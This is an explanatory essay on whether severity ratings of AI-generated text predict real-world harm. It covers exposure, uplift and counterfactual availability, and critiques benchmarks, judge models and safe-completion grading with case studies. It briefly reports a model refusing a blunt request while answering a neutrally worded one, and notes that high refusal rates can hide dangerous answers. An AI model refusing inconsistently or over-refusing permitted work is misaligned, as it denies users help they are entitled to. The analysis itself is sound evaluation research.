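# Do severity ratings of AI-generated text predict real harm?

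## What a severity rating is and what predicting harm would mean

A severity rating is a score or level for how harmful a text is. The rater may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or a judge model (a language model instructed to score another model's outputs against a written rubric). In each case the rater has little information beyond the text. AI developers, regulators and researchers rate AI-generated text this way and often treat the ratings as measures of risk. Downstream harm is real-world injury, loss or damage that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the text. Whether the ratings predict this harm is an empirical question, and a pair of real outputs shows why the answer is not obvious.

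In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE put a recipe generator online to help customers use up leftovers. When some customers entered household items that were not groceries, it produced recipes for chlorine gas, "poison bread sandwiches" and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe*. Anyone rating the chlorine recipe on its text alone would give it a high severity score. But the people who got such recipes were experimenting with the tool, and the article mentions no injuries.

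The other output concerned table salt. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced the sodium chloride in his diet with sodium bromide, bought online, after reading in OpenAI's ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. He hallucinated, tried to escape, and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they suspect that the reply concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic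 dilemma*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was working to reduce such risks and training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. It is uncertain how much of the injury can be attributed to the chatbot, since the man designed the experiment himself. Still, a rater who saw only the statement that bromide can replace chloride would probably put it near the bottom of the scale, because it contains no threat, slur or weapon.

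### Who uses ratings, and for what

The simplest use of severity ratings is to filter content. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* lists four levels (safe, low, medium and high), and a business that builds on the service chooses the level at which the filter starts to flag content. Ratings can also be used to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as refining a model by using people's evaluations or preferences as a reward signal. A rater's view of what looks harmful can therefore influence how the model behaves.

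Researchers and buyers use scores to compare models. HELM Safety, a suite of five benchmarks (fixed sets of test items), gives each model a single average score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of that suite, observes that such scores shape pre-release evaluations, procurement guidelines and the documents developers publish about their models, though people rarely audit what the scores measure. On three of the datasets, almost every model passes almost every item, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94, which makes it hard to distinguish the models.

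Ratings can also be about people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag conversations, trained staff then read them in context, and the company refers cases to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that the severity of a violation is one factor in what happens to the account.

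All of these uses assume that a higher severity rating means worse consequences, and companies sometimes say so. Microsoft also has a finer scale, from 0 to 7, and Microsoft's *Harm categories* says the level should indicate the "severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". But the descriptions of the levels concern a passage's wording and subject matter, such as how graphic it is or whether it praises violence, rather than the effects of showing it.

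### Four factors between a text and a harm

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A severity rating covers the severity at best. The probability has parts of its own, and the following breakdown separates them. It is a simplification made for the present purpose, not an established formula:

H = n × a × d × m

- H is the total harm that a text causes.
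- n is the number of people the text reaches. This is a simple count of exposure, which in full means how many people see a text, and how often.
- a is the share of those people who act on it.
- d is the change in their chance of success compared with their next best source.
- m is the size of the harm if they succeed.

"Success" fits cases where someone intends harm, but in an accident like the bromide case it has to mean that the bad outcome occurs. The formula also uses averages, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the people most likely to act are also the ones the text helps most.

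The easiest of the four to forget is d, which depends on counterfactual availability: how easily the same person could have got the same help or content elsewhere. If a web search would have served equally well, d is close to zero, however dreadful the text. Marginal harm is the harm that remains after subtracting what would have happened anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave an early and influential statement of the idea for open models, those whose inner parameters anyone can download. They asked how much risk such models add beyond that from web search, closed models and other existing technology, and found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies of misuse they assessed. They judged the added risk from automated hunting for software flaws to be low at the time, because attackers already had good tools. They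 judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because the new models let people with no skill make them, although Photoshop had long made such images possible. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with what is already available.

Researchers can estimate something close to d with experiments that measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with an AI model than a control group does without one. The size of the uplift depends on what the control group may use instead. In the bromide case, the doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. So d was large compared with asking a doctor, but nobody knows how large it was compared with an evening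 of searching the web.

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. An alarming output reaches 1,000 people, a bland one reaches a million, and m equals 1 for a brief illness.

| | Alarming output | Bland output |
|---|---|---|
| People reached (n) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who act (a) | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Change in chance of success (d) | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Size of the harm (m) | 100 | 1 |
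| Total harm (n × a × d × m) | 1 | 100 |
| Average harm per reader (a × d × m) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Added chance that a given reader's case ends in harm (a × d) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The bland output does a hundred times the damage, although the harm it can lead to is a hundred times smaller in each case.

A rater who sees only the two texts can make a fair estimate of m, because instructions for a poison gas plainly concern a worse harm than a bad night's sleep. An expert can also judge part of d from the text, by checking whether the instructions would work and whether they contain the details that a beginner would miss. The rest of d depends on what the reader already knew and could have found. A persuasive tone may hint at a, but the text doesn't show whether the reader is a customer fooling around with a recipe bot or a man planning his diet. The text doesn't show n either,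 though the operator of a service may know it. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023), for example, gives a tally of 144,000 visits and about 88,300 recipes by the time the chain retired the tool in March 2025. Those figures cover the whole tool, and the number of people who saw the chlorine recipe is much smaller and unpublished.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, multiplies rough factors in this way in a worked example that estimates the yearly legal cost of a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text. It multiplies a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to provoke such a failure (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600. The result is roughly $10,000 a year, which the paper offers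 only as an order of magnitude. Of the five numbers, only the failure rate came from the benchmark. At the same failure rate, a platform with a million daily users would face a cost roughly 100 to 1,000 times higher.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the outcome it is used to represent. A score can therefore predict one outcome well and another not at all, and "harm" covers at least three outcomes that people conflate.

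One is the per-exposure effect (a × d × m in the formula), the average change that a text causes in one person who reads or uses it. Someone deciding whether to show a text to the next user wants texts ranked by this quantity. Ranking by severity gives the right order in the invented example, since the alarming output does ten times as much expected harm per reader.

Another is total harm, which also depends on n. A regulator choosing which of two problems to tackle needs this ranking, and here the same rating puts the example in the wrong order. Something similar happens with real models in a trial benchmark by Yu and colleagues, which tests how chatbots respond to scripted and simulated mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave replies below the benchmark's "good" standard 12.5%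 of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference comes from reach, which the team put at 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol's platform and 3% for Claude Sonnet 5's. Reach alone would have produced a gap of nearly twenty times, so the burden per conversation must have been somewhat higher for Claude Sonnet 5, even though its total was far lower. These estimates are based on assumed usage, and the team says explicitly that they don't count observed injuries. A language model scored the replies, and its scores exactly matched an expert's on 77% of the 30 replies that the expert checked.

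The remaining meaning is identifying the individual cases that will end in harm. A company needs this when it decides which users to review, and it is much harder than ranking. In the example, the bland text is ten times more likely to harm a reader than the alarming one, so a reviewer who follows the severity rating watches the lower-risk group. Watching readers of the bland text instead would hardly help, because 9,999 of every 10,000 would be false alarms. This is mostly because harm is so rare, which better wording of the rubric cannot change. OpenAI also acknowledges that a single message may seem harmless when a pattern across a long conversation would not.

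### Why half the score need not mean half the harm

Even people who want only a ranking soon start to treat scores as quantities. When a developer reports that a new model's average toxicity score has fallen by half, readers conclude that the model is half as dangerous. Yu and colleagues use the example of a fall from 0.48 to 0.23 to argue that this conclusion is unjustified. Degrees on a thermometer are comparable because physicists tied the scale to fixed points, such as the freezing point of water. Nobody has tied a toxicity scale to any amount of injury, so we don't know what difference in harm, if any, a difference between two scores represents.

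The average severity rating can fall without any change in harm. In an invented example, nine of a model's ten replies are rude and score 0.45 each, and one is dangerous and scores 0.75. The average is 0.48. The developer retrains the model until the rude replies score about 0.17, the dangerous reply stays the same, and the average drops to 0.23. If only the dangerous reply ever hurt anybody, harm has not changed. Each reply's rating may be sensible, but averaging them treats a lot of mild rudeness as equivalent to a little danger.

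Separate levels have the same weakness as averages. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where the levels fall. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues call the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because test prompts stand in for an abstract idea of safety, and scores then stand in for the responses to the prompts.

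Checks on the raters mostly stay within this chain. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for harmfulness metrics and judge models, gives a metric partial credit for scoring harmful responses above safe ones, and full credit for also scoring them above responses that are unsafe in tone but irrelevant or useless. The stricter test is better because a useless answer has a d of about zero. But both tests still compare scores with labels on texts, so a judge model could score perfectly even if nobody knew whether a harmful response had ever harmed someone.

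Bengio and colleagues conclude that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. They cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

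### The case for using ratings anyway

None of this makes severity ratings useless, and critics sometimes understate the case for them. A judge model can score an output in seconds, while an uplift trial needs volunteers, a control group and much more time. Ratings are also available before release, when the developer can still change the model and no record of injuries could exist. For some harms, such as a biological attack, waiting for that record would be indefensible. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks ineffective or even harmful policies, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A rough ordering is also enough for many purposes, and *Searching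 for "Harmful Refusal"*, though critical, accepts that a score can still rank overall safety.

The four-factor breakdown gives this defence a more exact form. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log H = log n + log a + log d + log m

If a rating captures m perfectly and nothing else, and the four factors vary independently from text to text, the correlation between log m and log H is the square root of m's share of the variance in log H. If all four factors have the same standard deviation on the log scale, the correlation is 0.5, which is modest but useful. If m's standard deviation is three times that of each other factor, the correlation is about 0.87. Harms differ enormously in size, from an insult to an epidemic, so a rater who judges only m may be judging the factor that matters most. Ratings should predict harm best across very different kinds of content and worst within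 one kind, where m hardly varies.

The weak point is the assumption that n and a are independent of m. Alarming texts may well reach fewer people, because filters catch them and few users ask for them, and fewer of their readers may act, because the danger is obvious. Bland texts don't face these obstacles. The customer who received a recipe for chlorine gas had good reason to dismiss it, while the man who read that bromide could replace chloride saw nothing to warn him. If n and a fall as m rises, the correlation shrinks, and if they fall fast enough, it becomes negative.

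## How severity scores for model outputs are built

Most severity scores are based on little besides a judgement of the text's content, and many leave out even the size of the harm. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the main or only result is the share of prompts on which a model passes or fails. A pass rate counts a crude joke and a recipe for poison as one failure each.

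Microsoft's severity scale groups scores from 0 to 7 into four named levels: safe (0 and 1), low (2 and 3), medium (4 and 5) and high (6 and 7). *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), which compares the severity of models' answers with the severity of the prompts, uses the four named levels. Annotators rate each text separately for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and the highest rating becomes the overall severity. There is no category for other dangers, so the statement that bromide can replace chloride would presumably get zero in all four.

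Some newer schemes are also meant to account for factors that the text alone doesn't show, such as how likely anyone is to act on it or whether the same help is available elsewhere.

### OpenAI's safe-completion scores

For a long time, OpenAI trained its models to decide whether to answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this fails. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off a firework compound, but refused a blunter version of the same question. The paper's remedy, which OpenAI used in training GPT-5, is to score the answer instead of the request.

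During training, the model receives a reward for each answer:

r = h × s

The reward is h × s, where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, each between 0 and 1. In an invented example, complete dangerous instructions might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the operating details and refers the user to a licensed professional might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the reward were h + s instead, the dangerous instructions would get 1.0 and the refusal 1.1, so the reward would barely favor the refusal.

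The safety score s measures compliance with OpenAI's content policy. For illegal activity, the policy tests whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". This test is close to d, the change in someone's chance of success compared with their next best source, because an answer that repeats common knowledge doesn't lower the barrier. The policy therefore allows a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft. But the reward models score only the prompt and the final answer, which don't show what the user could have found elsewhere.

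The severity results in the paper come from a different grader. A judge model reads the conversation, without the policy, and places the last answer on a four-level scale that combines worst-case severity with likelihood:

| Level | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst-case harm is low, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | The worst-case harm is moderate, but unlikely |
| Moderate | The worst-case harm is moderate, with a non-trivial likelihood |
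| High | The worst-case harm is high, or a moderate or high harm is likely |

These descriptions overlap. Instructions for a terrible weapon that almost nobody could build fit the top level, because the worst-case harm is high, and also the bottom level, because harm is extremely unlikely. The judge's prompt, printed in an appendix to the paper, doesn't include the descriptions. It contains instructions to identify the category of harm, "reason about the likelihood", reason about the severity, and output a number from 0 to 3, but no rule for weighing likelihood against severity.

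The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, for about 36,000 graded answers per model. The test compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In both comparisons, the judge gave lower severity grades to the unsafe answers of the model with safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it graded 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers moderate or high, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

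Those percentages are shares of the failures, so a model can lower its share of serious failures by producing more mild ones. Ten serious failures out of 25 are 40%, but after 45 extra mild failures, the same ten are 14%. This could have affected the comparison here, because the experimental safe-completion model failed slightly more often than its counterpart on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. However, Yuan and colleagues also show the grades for the main set of prompts as shares of all answers, including safe ones, and those grades also shift towards milder ones. Extra mild failures therefore do not fully explain the fall in graded severity.

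### What the likelihood judgement rests on

From the conversation and what it learned in training, the judge can estimate whether instructions are complete and sometimes whether the user sounds determined. It has no information about how many people ask similar questions, how many of them act on the answers, or what this user would have done after a refusal. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained after forecasts of a 10% chance and adjust, but nobody has counted how often harm follows from answers that this judge considers unlikely to cause it.

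The paper does not check any grade against an outcome, and its design makes such a check impossible. OpenAI anonymised the prompts, and the models wrote the graded answers for the test. The original users had read different answers, so nothing they did afterwards could have resulted from the graded ones.

Yuan and colleagues did check whether people agree with the judge model's grades. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, three to five reviewers per comparison rated each answer's risk of enabling harm, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and the share they called clearly unsafe fell by half. In the experimental pair, the figures were 90% and 87%, and the clearly unsafe share fell by a third. This is good evidence that the milder grades aren't just a quirk of one judge model. But the reviewers, like the judge model, saw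 only the prompt and the answers.

The grades may still plausibly track something real. An answer without quantities or steps gives less help to a person who needs them, so d should fall unless the missing details are easy to find with a short search. The judge's prompt contains no instruction to check whether they are, and measuring the difference requires uplift trials.

### Adding availability to the score

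Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, do look. Their benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines, and they score each answer with this formula:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

- H is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. (It is not the total harm H of the four-factor formula.) Three language models vote on it, and human experts settle the ties.
- R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers.
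- E is executability, from 1 to 4: whether the instructions are complete and would work.
- N is net-new risk, from 1 to 4: how much the answer adds to what is publicly available.

To rate E, a language model uses web searches to write a ten-item checklist for the question. The checklist covers the resources, the steps and the ways to confirm success, and it marks the items that are essential to the procedure. A judge model then compares the answer with the checklist. To rate N, the system extracts up to ten technical claims from the answer and searches the web and specialist databases for each. It rates how easily someone could find each claim and how hard it would be to combine them. A final reviewer, also a language model, can give a high N even if every claim is public, as long as the answer is valuable because it combines them. This is sensible because someone relying on the next best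 source would have to find and combine the information themselves. N comes closest to d of all the quantities in these schemes.

The formula then reduces the effect of the novelty rating, N. If a question is at the highest hazard level and the answer is fully workable but contains nothing new, then H = 5, R = 1, E = 4 and N = 1, and the score is 5 × 1 × 5/8 = 3.125. If everything in the same answer were new, N would be 4 and the score would be 5. An answer that anyone could already find therefore gets 62.5% of the maximum score, although it would add almost no harm. The table compares the formula with an alternative, invented here, that rescales E and N to run from 0 to 1 and then multiplies them: H × R × (E − 1)/3 × (N − 1)/3.

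| Answer (R = 1) | H | E | N | Score with E + N | Score with a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable and new, worst hazard | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Workable but public, worst hazard | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.125 | 0 |
| Useless and public, worst hazard | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Workable and new, least hazard | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows are odder than the second, because a useless answer made of public facts outscores a workable and entirely new one. The useless answer scores higher because its question was about something worse. Multiplying E and N without shifting them would put these two answers in the right order, but a workable answer made of public facts would still get a quarter of the maximum score, because N cannot fall below 1.

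A developer deciding what to withhold may prefer to add the ratings rather than multiply them, because a sum errs on the side of caution. The search may find a document that a novice never would, and if the ratings are multiplied, a single mistaken "public" rating reduces a dangerous answer's score to zero. But a sum measures how hazardous the content is, with a discount for availability, so a reader who takes it as an estimate of added harm will overrate every answer that repeats a textbook.

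Which model looks worse also depends on how refusals are counted. In tests by Li and colleagues, o3 refused 82.2% of the hazardous questions and GPT-5.4 refused 18.8%. Across all questions, o3 averaged 0.597 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.440, but when only the questions each model answered are counted, o3 averaged 3.372 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.783. Li and colleagues conclude that a high refusal rate can hide dangerous answers. Part of the gap may arise because the two models answered different questions. The right average depends on whether real users give up after a refusal or keep trying, and the benchmark has no data on that.

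Li and colleagues tested their ratings on 173 questions, with three doctoral candidates in the relevant fields as experts. Each item took an expert about an hour and a half. Their agreement on a single overall harmfulness score was 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was higher on executability (0.811) and net-new risk (0.768). The experts evidently disagreed more about how to weigh these components than about the components themselves, which counts against graders like OpenAI's that have one judge combine likelihood and severity into a single number.

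The automated score matched the experts well, at 0.774 on a similar scale, while the best rival method reached 0.407. The comparison favours the automated score, though, because the target was the experts' ratings of E and N, combined by the same formula. In a more telling test, the researchers changed critical values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work and would add almost nothing to anyone's chance of success. The automated score fell by 27% on average, but judge models that gave a single overall rating scored the broken procedures almost as high as the working ones.

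### Weights for reach and for the cost of acting

Neither scheme includes n, the number of people a text reaches. Yu and colleagues propose a correction that goes part of the way:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate comes from a benchmark. Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category, taken from WildChat, a collection of about a million user queries. The example model is Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024.

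| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful replies per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(The last column follows from the formula. The main text of the paper swaps the refusal rates and the results of the last two categories, so the refusal rates here are those in its appendix.)

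The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about a thousand. The correction preserves the ranking of models within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence, but it may not preserve the ranking by total exposure. Yu and colleagues say that it preserves the ranking, but their own data contain a counterexample. Claude 3 Opus refused more than the smaller Llama 3 model on average over these four categories, 85.1% against 82.9%, but it refused less of the sexual content, which is by far the most common of the four in real use. Its total exposure is therefore higher, at about 2,000 harmful replies per 100,000 queries against about 1,370 for the Llama model.

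Few people would conclude that sexual content from a chatbot does a thousand times as much damage as its replies about self-harm. The two categories would do equal damage if the average bad reply about self-harm were a thousand times as harmful as the average bad sexual reply. That is not absurd if the self-harm replies include encouragement to suicide and the sexual content is mostly erotica. The correction also assumes that a model refuses real queries as often as test prompts in the same category, but the two rates may differ a great deal. Yu and colleagues use the numbers to show that prevalence matters, and the numbers are sufficient for that purpose.

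Of the 36 benchmarks in the review that grade severity, only 14 have a principled justification for their scales, drawn from earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. A severity level taken from a usage policy has a documented origin, but it still depends on the policy writers' opinion about what is worse. Yu and colleagues point to the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine as a better model. Benchmarks grade text that may never injure anyone, whereas doctors use that scale to grade injuries that have already happened, so they can compare the grades with who survived.

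In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) address a, the share of people who act, by multiplying the severity of a response by its "execution likelihood", the probability that the threat becomes reality given the response. They model this likelihood as falling when the act's cost to the person who carries it out rises. With invented numbers, a catastrophe of severity 5 and likelihood 0.01 scores 0.05, while a cheaper act, a petty fraud of severity 2 and likelihood 0.2, scores 0.4 and ranks higher.

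It makes sense to include the time and resources a harmful act takes, but they explain only part of why people don't do harm. Slashing a neighbour's tyres takes a kitchen knife and a minute, yet hardly anyone does it, because most people don't want to and the rest fear being caught. A probability based only on time and resources will be too high for acts like this. It also isn't compared with the probability of harm without the response, so a fraud that would have happened anyway counts in full. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) instead uses a seven-point scale for how likely a particular user is to come to harm.

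### Agreement between raters

A person or a model assigns each severity score, and noise in that step limits how well the score can predict harm. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If Krippendorff's alpha can stand in for reliability, the experts' overall harmfulness rating, with an alpha of 0.568, could correlate with real harm at no more than about 0.75. Better agreement would raise this maximum, but the actual correlation could still be much lower.

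Developers often report raw agreement between a judge model and human raters, which overstates the judge's reliability because some agreement occurs by chance. If two raters each call 90% of replies harmful, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 88%, Cohen's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, is only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. On a sample of 100 dialogues, the judge model in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark that grades counselling dialogues for harm, agreed with human annotators 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge caught more than nine in ten of the replies that the annotators considered harmful, so its errors must be mainly false alarms. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on tasks not specific to harm and found that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected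 figure by 33 to 41 percentage points for all of them.

Some judge models do much better. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which asked whether a reply violated a specific rule, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between two people. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), hate speech scores based only on human ratings correlated at 0.92 with scores based only on language model ratings, across 5,990 comments. On tasks like these, a judge model is a fair substitute for a human rater.

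Judge models also tend to agree with each other more than people do. In *Rating the Raters*, they did so on nine of the ten questions about each comment. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.861 among nine models and 0.662 among people. The exception was a question about genocide, on which the models agreed less than people did. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, that judge models from 2024 ranked harmful outputs more like one another than like the students or experts in the study. Those models also called fewer outputs harmful than people did.

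This consistency doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text and may share the same mistakes. *HarmMetric Eval* found that judge models tended to rate empty offers of help, such as "I'd be happy to help", as harmful, even when their instructions said to count them as harmless. In that comparison of nearly 20 metrics, two old methods that measure word overlap with a reference answer did better than the judge models, and the best existing metric scored 0.823 out of 1. Models also differ in how severely they rate the same material. *StereoTales* (2026), which had 23 models rate the harmfulness of stereotypes, found that Google's Gemini and Gemma models gave consistently lower ratings than people, by up to about a point, while several OpenAI models were close to the human average or slightly above it. A developer can therefore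 change a model's severity score by using a different judge model.

According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judge models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that even when judges do well in validation, their accuracy can fall to near chance on outputs that come from a different model or look different from those used to validate them. If bland advice is as harmful as the bromide case suggests it could be, the ratings are least reliable where they would be most useful, because anyone can see that a bomb recipe is dangerous without a rating.

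### One number or a profile

A benchmark score averages many such ratings, and the average is easier to interpret if all the items measure the same thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* tests whether they do in HarmBench, the one relevant dataset in the HELM Safety suite that still distinguishes between models. If a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explained the results, one number per model and a few properties of each item should predict which items the model passes. The team took the results of 81 models on 398 items, fitted statistical models to four-fifths of them, and used these to predict the rest. They measured the error by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

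The best version with a single trait had a log-loss of 0.322. Using three traits, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, lowered the log-loss to 0.258 and did better in all five repetitions. The copyright trait differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised. Without the copyright items, two traits predicted only slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293). The evidence is therefore strong for a separate copyright trait but weaker for further divisions. The ratings also came from two judge models, so errors in their ratings carry over into the analysis.

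Copyright items make up a quarter of the test, so a developer can raise a model's score by fixing only those items, without changing its answers about weapons. Similarly, an average toxicity score can fall without any change in harm.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, also reject single pass rates, but they are more optimistic that a model's risk "can be characterized from the content, severity, and variation of its safety failures". They collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models and scored them by category. The resulting profiles differ sharply. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising content. The best case for reading the text closely is their correct argument that two models may fail equally often on a request for harassment but pose different risks, because one produces crude insults and the other a step-by-step plan.

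The harmfulness score averages a grade from an automated scorer and a win rate, which is how often a small judge model picks the output as the more harmful of two. These measures correlate at only 0.41. Ma and colleagues treat this as a reason to combine them, so that a model counts as robustly harmful only if it ranks high on both. But if two measures of the same quantity agree so weakly, at least one must be measuring something else, and without data on outcomes there is no way to tell which. The win rate is also relative, so if every model's outputs became equally more dangerous, all the win rates could stay the same.

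Ma and colleagues also report that harmfulness grows with a model's general capability, but the correlation (0.35, p = 0.149) could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that more capable models produce a wider variety of harmful content (0.55, p = 0.018). Even if every text in the collection were scored perfectly, the scores would only partly justify the word "risk" in their premise. The models wrote these outputs for a study, so the collection has no readers and cannot show how many people would meet such content in ordinary use or what they would do with it.

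## Flagged and unflagged vaccine stories on Facebook

Facebook counts how many people read the links on its site. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, published in Science in 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used those counts to compare a rating of COVID-19 vaccine stories with the stories' estimated effect on all of Facebook's US users. People wrote the stories, not language models, but the study is relevant here because researchers have rarely estimated how rated texts affected a whole population.

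Professional fact-checkers supplied the rating by flagging links they judged false, out of context or a mixture of true and false. Allen and colleagues compared the flagged links with unflagged "vaccine-sceptical" stories, which implied that the vaccine might damage people's health. Many of the sceptical stories came from mainstream news outlets.

### From 130 headlines to 233 million users

The team began with two survey experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. They said how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing the post. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not vary significantly with age, gender,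 party or earlier intentions, but it varied widely between items.

The other experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles widely shared on Facebook. Separate raters judged the headlines on several features, such as how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, and whether they suggested that the vaccine helps or harms a person's health.

These 130 headlines were a tiny part of what Facebook users saw. The team therefore collected 13,206 links about the vaccine that had appeared in the first three months of 2021 and had more than 100 public shares. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict how persuasive each of these links would be. Then they weighted each prediction by the link's views. In outline:

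change per user = sum over all links of (views × predicted effect per view) / number of users

The number of users was about 233 million. The figures in the table come from a news report on the study, published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

| | Flagged misinformation | Unflagged sceptical stories |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
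| Predicted effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Change in vaccination intentions per user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged stories did about 46 times as much damage in total as the flagged ones. The flagged links received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views across all the links.

The figures for flagged stories are reasonably consistent. These stories received 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or one view for every 27 users. A loss of 0.05 points per user therefore means a loss of about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points in the first experiment. The unflagged stories had a smaller effect per view, so it would take more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million, to cause 46 times the total loss.

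### The doctor's death

The most viewed link was a South Florida Sun Sentinel article, which the Chicago Tribune republished, headlined "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". The headline added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021) explains that the article was factual and noted that nobody had found a link between the shot and the death. ClickOrlando's *Florida doctor who died after getting vaccine died of natural cause* (2021) reports that the medical examiner's office classified the death as natural in April 2021. The doctor had died of a condition that can cause internal bleeding, and an official said there was no medical certainty that the vaccine had caused it.

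The link had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. If its headline lowered vaccination intentions by 0.21 points per view, about a sixth of the average for flagged links, it did as much damage as all of them together.

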